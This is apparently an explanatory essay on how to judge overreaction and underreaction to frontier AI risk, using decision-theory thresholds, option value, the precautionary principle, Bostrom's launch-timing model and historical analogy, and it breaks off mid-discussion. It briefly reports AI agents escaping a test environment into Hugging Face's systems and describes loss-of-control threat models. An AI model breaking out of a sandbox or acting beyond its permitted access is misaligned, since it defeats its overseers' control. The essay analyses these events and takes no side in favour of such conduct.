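# Paranoia and complacency in governing advanced AI: how history shapes the case for caution

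## What overreaction and underreaction mean

People who govern a risky technology can overreact, giving up money, freedom or time to guard against a danger that does not exist, or underreact, leaving a real danger alone until it does damage. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people usually call these errors paranoia and complacency. Those who worry about paranoia cite past alarms that came to nothing, while those who worry about complacency cite past disasters that somebody had predicted. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it became much more intense in the autumn of 2026.

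In July, AI agents running on models made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), called the reaction to these events a "full-blown panic". Two months later, Ken Williams (2026), a former US Army chaplain and ethics teacher, listed the same two events in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* as evidence that American citizens, companies and government were failing to meet the challenge of AI.

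The two writers hardly disagree about what happened. The columnist stresses that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards before the break-in, and Williams stresses that no human directed it, but both can be true. They are also looking at different responses. The columnist is looking at the headlines and the politicians hurrying to propose laws, while Williams is looking at the laws themselves, and counts one AI-specific bill passed by Congress that term. To decide whether either is right, a reader would need to know how likely serious harm was, how bad it would be, what downsides a stronger response would have, how much harm it would prevent, and how much of this anyone could have worked out in the autumn of 2026. Neither writer tries to answer all of these questions.

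### Four outcomes

The simplest way to lay out the possibilities is to ask whether the danger was real and whether anyone acted on it.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Heeded warning: the action prevents or reduces the harm | **Missed warning**: the harm comes and nobody has acted in time |
| **The danger is not real** | **False alarm**: the precaution costs something and prevents nothing | Rightly ignored warning: no harm, no cost |

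The two possible errors are false alarms and missed warnings. Real cases are harder to classify, because both dangers and responses vary in size. In *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, a study of six foreign-policy and public-safety failures, Christoph Meyer (2016) therefore breaks each error into parts. A government can misjudge a threat's probability or severity. It can choose a response that is the wrong scale or that creates new dangers. It can also act too early or too late.

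In the swine flu outbreak of 2009, for instance, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly, but was slow to recognise and announce that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu. The volcanic ash cloud of 2010 is harder to classify. Aviation authorities closed northern European airspace under a rule that pilots should avoid ash at any concentration. Flights fell by more than 80 per cent in three days, which disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities began to reopen the airspace in zones, according to how much ash each contained. Meyer counts the closure as an overreaction, but whether the danger was real depended on how much ash was in the air and where.

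### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

The table sorts cases by how they turned out, which nobody knows when deciding. Suppose forecasters give a river town a 30 per cent chance of flooding tonight. Evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the river flooded. The expected benefit is 30 per cent of $10 million, or $3 million, which exceeds the cost, so the mayor is right to order it. There is a 70 per cent chance that the river won't flood and the evacuation will be remembered as a false alarm, but it will still have been a good decision. If the mayor doesn't order an evacuation, there is the same 70 per cent chance that this bad decision will look shrewd.

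Meyer observes that scholars often acknowledge this distinction but rarely heed it. It is hard to keep in mind because people who know how events turned out overestimate how much anyone could have foreseen. Meyer's example is the genocide in Rwanda. The early warnings that many writings describe as plentiful and high-quality were, on closer examination, vague, lacking in credibility, or hardly warnings at all.

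Most of the academic vocabulary for overreaction and underreaction comes from the political scientist Moshe Maor, who studies "disproportionate policy". *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change* (Maor, Tosun and Jordan, 2017) describes a response as proportionate when its costs fit its benefits and its means fit its ends. An overreaction imposes costs that are too high for the benefits. Identifying an underreaction requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had people acted differently. For example, a commuter who took the back road and arrived late may wonder whether the motorway would have been quicker, but can't go back and check.

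Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, writes the comparison as a small inequality. Take the benefits of the policy that a government actually adopted and subtract its costs; call the result NetU(A). Do the same for a sufficient and timely response that it could have adopted, and call that NetU(C). The government has underreacted if

NetU(A) − NetU(C) < 0.

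According to a footnote in the paper, the same inequality also covers overreaction. It therefore shows that a policy fell short of a better one, but not whether the better one was stronger or weaker. Maor also counts perceived benefits and costs alongside objective ones, so two people with different fears can do the calculation honestly and disagree.

The costs and benefits of a response have to be compared with those of the best available alternative. In the river town, suppose the mayor could have spent $200,000 to keep buses on standby and post a watch on the levee, and that this would have spared the town $9 million of harm in a flood. The expected benefit is then $2.7 million and the net gain is $2.5 million, compared with a net gain of $2 million for evacuating at once. Full evacuation is better than doing nothing but worse than the cheaper plan, because it costs $800,000 more and adds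 only $300,000 in expected benefit.

Maor's formula measures a policy's results and has no condition about knowledge. Meyer supplies one. In his account, people fail when they do not use the knowledge and means available at the time, or when they spend heavily on a threat they could realistically have met by much cheaper or safer means. Together, the two accounts give definitions that do not depend on luck. An **overreaction** is a response whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits, given what people could know when they chose it. An **underreaction** is a response, or the lack of one, that leaves a danger larger than was worth accepting, given what people could know at the time. The action threshold, which is how likely a harm must be before a precaution is worth taking, depends on how bad each error would be.

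"Could know" is a stricter standard than "knew", because a mayor who never asked for the forecast cannot plead ignorance of it. The standard also changes with time. Maor and colleagues point out that people may see the same policy as disproportionate at one time and proportionate at another. In the ash cloud case, for example, a blanket closure is easier to defend on the first day than on the fourth, when measurements are coming in.

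### Too strong and too weak at once

Because most policies affect more than one risk, a single policy can overreact to one and underreact to another. The clearest case is Meyer's account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners assumed the worst about the weapons they believed Iraq had, but thought wishfully about what would follow the fall of the regime. Because the Pentagon did the planning, the plans didn't account for what the State Department knew about the risk of sectarian violence, and civil conflict followed.

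Something similar comes up in arguments over AI. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion objects to a proposed treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay grants that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but argues that it could also help scientists develop vaccines quickly, including against natural diseases, and that a ban would block both. If that is right, a ban strict enough to deal with one danger would leave the world more exposed to another. How much more exposed depends on whether the treaty would forbid the useful systems, which the essay does not settle.

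Donald Trump was similarly relaxed about one danger and alarmed about another when he answered a reporter in September 2026. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none, and that his concern was the position America would be in "if we don't win AI", as Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Building fast suits his concern about losing, but it may make extinction more likely.

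### "Paranoia" and "complacency" as charges

To call someone paranoid is to say that the evidence does not support their fear and that the fear comes from a suspicious or excitable temperament. To call someone complacent is to say that the evidence does support a fear, but comfort, habit or self-interest keeps them from feeling it. The claims about evidence and character need separate support, but people often offer one as proof of the other.

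Much of the commentary of autumn 2026 shifted between the two. When the press reported that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity", the Los Angeles Times column suggested that the motive might be legal prudence, boasting about the product's power, or a wish to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such a stir, and complained that hardly anyone had asked where his claims came from. These are reasonable questions about a witness, and the answers affect how much weight his word deserves, but they don't change the size of the danger. Likewise, Coxon's resignation is some evidence that he was sincere but very little evidence that he was right.

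In an essay that Welborn (2026) excerpted in *How to Worry About AI*, the policy writer Oren Cass worried that his own habits of mind might lead him to reject any prediction of cataclysm, even a correct one. He had spent years arguing against catastrophic predictions about climate change, and he saw the same contest between "catastrophism and complacency" starting again with AI.

Maor's work gives a further reason to keep character out of the definitions, since governments misjudge their responses for many reasons other than temperament. He distinguishes four kinds of underreaction, and in two of them the decision-makers estimate the danger accurately. In "directed" underreaction, their organisation's rules and structure limit them to small steps in the right direction. In "forced" underreaction, they expect outside actors to punish anything bolder. In the other two, "symbolic" underreaction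 and plain inaction, they underestimate the risk. Coxon's description of the AI companies, quoted in TheWrap's *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, includes both accurate and mistaken estimates of the danger. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them well but were locked in a race. If he is right, "complacency" fairly describes OpenAI, but Anthropic's case is closer to forced underreaction, so telling its staff to worry more would change nothing.

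Overreaction can be deliberate too. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected leaders sometimes overreact to please voters and underreact to escape blame. In some emergencies they may choose an outsized response because it works. His example, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, is the banking crisis of 2008, when central banks lent freely against collateral that nobody could value and the US Congress allotted $700 billion to the rescue, a sum it later cut to $475 billion. "Overreaction" may be the wrong word for this. If the size of the commitment stopped the panic, the response may have been proportionate once that benefit is counted.

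### The harms in dispute

Frontier models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, write text and computer code, and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named three kinds of risk in a September essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*: people might lose control of AI systems, criminals or terrorists might use them for hacking or to make biological weapons, and the economy might suffer a severe shock. Loss of control is unfamiliar, unlike misuse and economic disruption, which are familiar kinds of risk whatever their size. The fear is that AI systems will help build more capable successors, which will do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement), until there are systems that pursue their own aims and that nobody can stop. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic,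 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Others reject the premises. The Persuasion essay argues that intelligence is not one measurable quantity on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement levels off like most processes, and that machines will not spontaneously develop goals of their own. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls the extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on critical assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, engineered germs and deliberate changes to the climate) and found large practical obstacles to each, though they did not rule extinction out.

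Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions is fair, but it also applies to confident claims that the risk is low. No AI system has taken control from humanity, and if one had exterminated us, nobody would be here to record it. Every estimate of the worst outcome, high or low, therefore rests on reasoning about steps that have not yet happened or on comparisons with cases that are not quite the same.

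Such a comparison begins with a **reference class**, the set of past cases that a new case is judged to belong to. Someone wondering whether a new café will survive might look at other cafés, earlier shops on the same corner, or the owner's previous ventures, and get three different answers. The **base rate** is how often the outcome occurred within the class. If a kitchen smoke alarm has gone off forty times and there was a fire once, the base rate of fire is one in forty.

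With AI, the first difficulty is choosing a class of cases to compare it with. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a reprinted Bloomberg editorial, treats the rogue-agent incidents as lapses of oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. The Persuasion essay groups AI with the printing press, railways, aviation and nuclear energy, technologies that societies learned to regulate. Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, groups the alarm about AI with the fears of the pandemic. More than 1,300 computer scientists who called for a slowdown placed AI in a class with very few members when they modelled their appeal on Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about the potential power of nuclear weapons.

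## Weighing a false alarm against a missed warning

If a flood came, evacuating the river town would save ten times what it cost. The mayor was therefore right to evacuate at any chance of flooding above 10 per cent, even if a flood was unlikely. That 10 per cent was the mayor's action threshold. The same calculation works for any precaution, and it helps show what people disagree about when they argue over AI.

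### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a danger is real and L the loss it would cause. Let e be the share of that loss that a precaution would remove, and C the cost of the precaution, which people pay whether or not the danger is real. The precaution saves eL if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, so its expected benefit is p × e × L. It is worth taking when that exceeds C, or in other words when

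p > C / (eL).

Suppose C is 1, L is 50 and e is 0.4. The precaution prevents 20 units of loss if the danger is real, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. An official who faces twenty such dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, can expect 19 false alarms. She spends 20 units on precautions and can expect to prevent 20 units of loss, so she breaks even. If each danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, she can still expect nine alarms in ten to be false, but the same spending now prevents 40 units of loss. A long run of false alarms is therefore compatible with either a sound policy or a bad one, and nobody can tell which without knowing the costs.

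The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The precaution costs 5 instead of 1 | 25% |
| The loss is 500 instead of 50 | 0.5% |
| The precaution removes 4% of the loss instead of 40% | 50% |
| The precaution removes 2% of the loss | 100% |

In the last row the precaution costs as much as it could ever save, so it isn't worth buying even against a certain disaster.

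Public debate is mostly about p, the probability of catastrophe, and New Humanist collected some estimates of it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity well below 1 per cent. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts was 5 per cent, for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century if superintelligence arrives. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said 10 per cent within 30 years without strong regulation, and Dario Amodei said 10 to 25 per cent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. These people are answering slightly different questions, but they do disagree. At a threshold of 5 per cent, LeCun would refuse the precaution and Hinton and Amodei would take it. If the precaution cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.5 per cent, and only someone with an estimate close to LeCun's could object.

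Some of the disagreement is about C, the cost of the precaution. The Persuasion essay objected that a treaty banning superintelligence would block vaccine research, which would raise C. C also depends on who takes the precaution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence. Each state does better to pause once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds its expected gain from racing, and that threshold depends on how far one state is ahead of the other.

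The least-known number is e. A year's delay helps only as much as the safety work done in that year, and the economist Li Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection such work provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that could either develop AI at full speed or first put all its computing power into safety research. Full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting group's judgment, not from data. Doing safety research first lowers the chance to 8 per cent, provided that the research is reasonably productive. If its productivity is less than 57 per cent of what Gan assumes, no plan can both cap the monthly risk and keep the delay to a year. A slowdown without extra safety work would raise the total risk, because existing models would have more months in which to cause trouble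 and the next model would be no safer.

Precautions also vary in size, and each has its own threshold. The mayor's cheaper standby plan was worth adopting at any chance of flooding above about 2 per cent. A full evacuation cost $800,000 more than the standby plan and would have saved only $1 million more in a flood, so choosing it over standby made sense only above 80 per cent. Similarly, an estimate of p that justifies doing something about AI may be far too low to justify a ban. Supporters of a ban have to show that it is better than the next strictest measure, not just better than doing nothing.

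### How strong the evidence has to be

The formula assumes that the official knows p, but she usually has only a warning of doubtful quality. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the middle of the twentieth century, deals with this case. A radar operator sees a faint blip that could be an aircraft or noise, and has to decide how bright a blip must be before he raises the alarm.

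In the example, acting gains 19 units if the danger is real (20 saved, less the cost of 1) and wastes 1 unit if it isn't, so acting is worthwhile when the odds of danger are better than 1 to 19. Suppose that dangers of this kind are real one time in a hundred (odds of 1 to 99). To justify acting, the warning must then be more than about 5.2 times (99/19) as likely to appear when there is a danger as when there is none. If the precaution costs 5 units, the warning must be more than 33 times as likely. If the precaution costs 1 unit but the loss is 500, the ratio falls to about 0.2, and the official should act with no warning at all, or even after mildly reassuring news. The strength of evidence needed rises with the loss from a false alarm and falls with the loss from a missed warning.

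A radar operator who responds to fainter blips will detect more aircraft, but will also send up fighters more often when nothing is there. Changing the threshold always trades one error for the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a better radar. For the same reason, people who disagree about how cautious to be with AI can still agree to fund better tests.

Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, applied this reasoning to the body, calling it the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast because one insensitive enough to ignore toast might also miss a fire. Nesse argued that pain, fever, vomiting and panic evolved to work the same way. Each does little harm, and lacking one when it is needed can be fatal, so they often occur when they aren't needed. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 100 of an animal's calories,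 and that staying put when the rustle is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 100,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in a thousand. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary, but no other policy would do better on average.

This is some comfort to people whose alarms about AI came to nothing, but it doesn't justify every alarm. The principle depends on the response doing little harm when it isn't needed. It also explains why doctors can usually give painkillers safely, since the body rarely needs the full pain response. Evolution refined that response over countless generations, whereas nobody has had repeated chances to practice regulating superintelligence. The simple formula also leaves out the way frequent false alarms eventually lead people to ignore or disable the warning system.

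### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

Besides acting or not acting, decision-makers can often wait and find out more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of doing damage worth 50. Launching it now has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4, which is better than never launching it. But suppose a year of study would reveal whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9. The developers could then launch only if the technology proved safe, for an expected value of 90 per cent of 9, or 8.1. They should wait, even though launching now passes an ordinary cost-benefit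 test.

The answer depends on whether developers can limit the damage after launch and whether study can reveal the dangers beforehand. If the developers could withdraw a dangerous product after it had done only 2 units of damage, launching now would be worth 8.8, and waiting would be a mistake. If study reveals nothing because the dangers only show up in use, waiting a year and launching anyway is worth 3.1, less than launching today.

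Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that this learning happens over time, and find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from real-world use, which generally favours faster adoption because it reveals harms sooner. As Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains, this argument suits harms such as job losses, which are hard to assess without a market,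 and is weaker if nobody can undo the rollout. It therefore offers little guidance on loss of control, which might be irreversible by the time there is clear evidence of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both over time and from use. They find that a regulator who doesn't know which kind is at work gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can scale up and adjusting the cap over time.

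Too much caution can do irreversible harm, just as too little can. Nobody recovers from extinction, but people who die of cancer while a cure is a year late don't come back either. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. New Humanist raises the concern that frightened democracies turn to emergency powers, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no sunset clauses that would force legislators to rethink it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in UnHerd's interview *Nick Bostrom* (2023). He counts a global surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

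Some of these losses are more permanent than others. Legislators can repeal a statute, though they rarely do. If a cure comes late, the loss is permanent for the patients who die waiting, but humanity still gets the cure. Extinction is permanent for everyone. How strongly irreversibility favours caution therefore depends partly on whether we focus on humanity or on those patients.

### The precautionary principle

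Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The threshold formula already implies this, since p can be far short of certainty and still exceed C/(eL).

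Strong versions of the precautionary principle require people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. Under such a rule, doubt counts against the activity, and what is lost by stopping it may not count at all. ITIF (2019), an American think tank that opposes the principle, sorts precautionary policies on AI into three grades, based on whether they treat it as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous unless proven safe, or too dangerous without strict regulation. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gans, writing in Business & Finance, saw the letter as an application of the precautionary principle. A six-month pause is a mild application, closer to keeping options open than to demanding proof of safety.

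Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks too, the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until its makers prove it safe exposes patients to the disease, and one who blocks nuclear power may end up with more coal power. If the principle applies to every risk, it forbids both the activity and a ban on it. Sunstein thought people miss this because some risks are vivid to them and others aren't, so in practice the principle blocks whatever they already fear.

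One reply is to reserve the principle for catastrophes. Sunstein himself was willing to guard against the worst case when it is catastrophic and nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that this is reasonable only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, face a realistic and unacceptable danger, and care little about what they could gain beyond the safe minimum that caution would secure. Another reply is that a precaution should pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a ban on AI would itself risk a catastrophe, the principle favours a milder measure over the ban. This removes the contradiction but brings back the weighing of harms against benefits that strong versions of the principle were meant to avoid.

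People sometimes stretch Sunstein's point into an argument against precaution itself. ITIF lists ten ways in which precautionary policies hold AI back, including slower development, higher prices and weaker economic growth. The list shows that C is greater than zero, but a list of costs can't show whether C is greater than p × e × L.

### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Bostrom disagrees with the cautious over Gardiner's condition about gains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, so his later position surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that there is no safe minimum to fall back on. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise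 kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

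(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The figure of 1,400 years depends on AI abolishing ageing. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) notes that he offers no clinical evidence for this. If successful AI added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The result also changes a great deal if later years of life count for less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's medium setting, his formulas give a break-even risk of about 44 per cent. Most people would still find these numbers shockingly high.

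The 97 per cent also belongs to a now-or-never choice, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and let it shrink at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

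or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Roughly speaking, people should keep waiting as long as another year removes more risk of catastrophe than they run of dying from ordinary causes in that year. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
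| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, it finishes soon, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. So a person who agrees with Bostrom about everything except the speed of safety research could favour launching today or waiting nine years. Gan identified the same unknown through a different argument.

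Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready and before its release, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on test results. In his model, a system's probability of failing a test equals its true risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk is eight times as likely to fail as one with a 10 per cent risk, but one with a 20 per cent risk is only twice as likely. Such tests are good at detecting very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing between systems with similar risks.

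Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, look pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. It might push the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap once it ended. He says that for these and other reasons, his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

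### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. He counts only people who are alive now. A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of everyone yet to be born, in multiples of the 40 years that each living person has left. Suppose that extinction would destroy V, but that humanity would keep it by never launching or by launching successfully. Success is then worth 35 + V and never launching is worth 1 + V, so the break-even risk is 34/(35 + V). When V is zero, this is Bostrom's 97 per cent. When V is 1,000, it is about 3 per cent. The supposition favours caution, since humanity might lose its future in some other way, but the drop is so steep that the choice of whether to count future people matters more than any of the medical assumptions.

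Earlier work reached similar conclusions. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper also ignores what living people want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for a shot at living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he is angry that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also thinks the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers will nevertheless remember.

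Bostrom answered similar complaints when readers discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong. He does not believe that only existing people matter, but he thinks that view may be one component of a sensible ethics and that its implications are worth knowing. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have risked everything for a slim hope of immortality. A defender of the paper pointed out that people act as if they care much more about living relatives than distant descendants, and that in one survey people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. That is a fair point about how much weight people give the future in practice, but the model gives it none, and few people would be indifferent if everyone became infertile tomorrow.

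In ordinary surgery the patient decides, but a decision about when to build advanced AI affects eight billion people at once. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier date than the young and comfortable, but averaging over everyone cannot settle who gets to choose.

### The fear of a permanent halt

Bostrom's worry about too much caution is older than the paper. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, quotes the end of the UnHerd interview, where Bostrom said he had begun to fear a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before, and he still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was. But the momentum of that concern bothered him. He said that public opinion moves in herds, and that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. Humanity might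 then die of something else, such as an engineered disease, that AI could have helped to prevent.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, agreed that overshooting was possible. But he thought underreaction "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He, too, regards never building advanced AI as a catastrophe, but he expects an overreaction to cause a long and wasteful delay instead, which he called a realistic way for things to go moderately badly.

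Much therefore depends on how often an overreaction would become permanent. Suppose that extinction loses 100 units of value, a permanent ban loses 90 and a long delay loses 1. If one overreaction in twenty became a permanent ban, the average overreaction would lose about 5 units, and Bensinger would easily be right about how the losses compare. If half of them did, the average loss would be about 45, much closer to the loss from extinction.

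Bostrom has since suggested how a temporary halt might become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and if they are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have a reason to. He adds that competition would probably prevent this unless a single body controlled the timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and mostly sides with Bensinger, doubts that societies lock themselves in so firmly. He puts the chance that humanity never builds advanced AI, if it is technically feasible and civilisation survives, at between 1 and 10 per cent. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Rob Miles, who expects society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic measures that don't help much and failing to take simple ones that would.

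Three years later, companies are still building more capable AI models, and Congress has done little to stop them. So far, Bensinger has been right about which error was more likely. It is harder to say whether a ban would last, because nobody has tried one on superintelligence, and any estimate has to rely on what happened to bans and taboos on other technologies.

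## How a past event becomes a guide to a new one

Two people using past bans to predict whether a ban on superintelligence would last might reach different answers because one thinks of chemical weapons and the other of alcohol in 1920s America. Each is using a **historical analogy**, an inference that a present case will share the causes or outcome of a past case it resembles. Political scientists have studied these inferences mainly in decisions about war, and psychologists have tested them in experiments. Their work helps explain why people who know much the same history disagree so sharply about AI.

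### Recall, matching and inference

Suppose forecasters tell the mayor of the river town to expect three days of heavy rain in April. She remembers that the town flooded twelve years ago, compares the two cases, and finds that the river, the month and the three days of rain match. Because the earlier rain ended in a flood, she expects this one to as well. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes the same sequence of recall, matching and inference. It adds a last step, evaluation, in which people check that the comparison is coherent and that its conclusion doesn't contradict what they already know about the present case.

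Suppose the old flood happened because fallen trees jammed the arches of the bridge and the water backed up behind them. The town has since built a new bridge without arches, so the cause of that flood is gone even though the rain and the month still match. The mayor compared the details that were easiest to see and remember, and missed the cause. She could also make the opposite mistake. If a landslide half-blocked the river in a dry August, the danger would have much the same cause as last time, but nothing about the weather would remind her of the old flood.

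Recall seems to be the weakest step. In early experiments, people who had studied a set of cases were later shown a new one. They mostly remembered old cases that looked like it on the surface, and missed the more useful ones that shared its pattern of cause and effect. Critics objected that memory tests are artificial, and showed that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to persuade somebody. But those people might have been inventing parallels on the spot. Gentner reports that Trench and Minervino settled the point in 2015 with popular films their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a case about a new situation that shared its underlying structure with one of the films. When the situation also looked like the film, 70 per cent of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't.

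Surface likeness is of some use, because things that look alike often work alike. But it can also bring a case to mind for poor reasons, though experts are better than novices at recalling cases with the same structure. The appeal modelled on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt resembled it partly because scientists were again writing to warn a government. That resemblance alone is no evidence that AI and atomic bombs are dangerous in similar ways.

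People do better once they have two cases side by side, because they prefer to match connected chains of causes over isolated details, but they can match only the causes they believe in. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American hawks compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, an aggressor who would keep going until somebody stopped him. Doves compared the Persian Gulf to Vietnam and expected a long war that the public would come to hate. Each side could point to real similarities, but listing more of them would not have settled the argument, which depended on whether the shared features had produced the earlier outcome.

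An inference from a past event can fail even when the new case closely resembles it, because people may be wrong about the past and carry the mistake into the new case. In 1938, at Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. The usual lesson is that leaders should stand firm against aggressors. That lesson depends on the claim that firmness in 1938 would have prevented the war or made it less terrible, a counterfactual that historians still argue about.

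Evaluation ought to catch such errors, but busy officials often skip it. According to *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), the historian Ernest May found that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind and don't test whether it fits.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

By the end of June 1965, American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for more than four months. President Lyndon Johnson was close to a decision that would raise the number of American troops in the South from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to work out how Johnson and his advisers reached that decision. He argues that analogies help policymakers in six ways. They help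 define the situation, show what is at stake and suggest what to do. They also help policymakers judge whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

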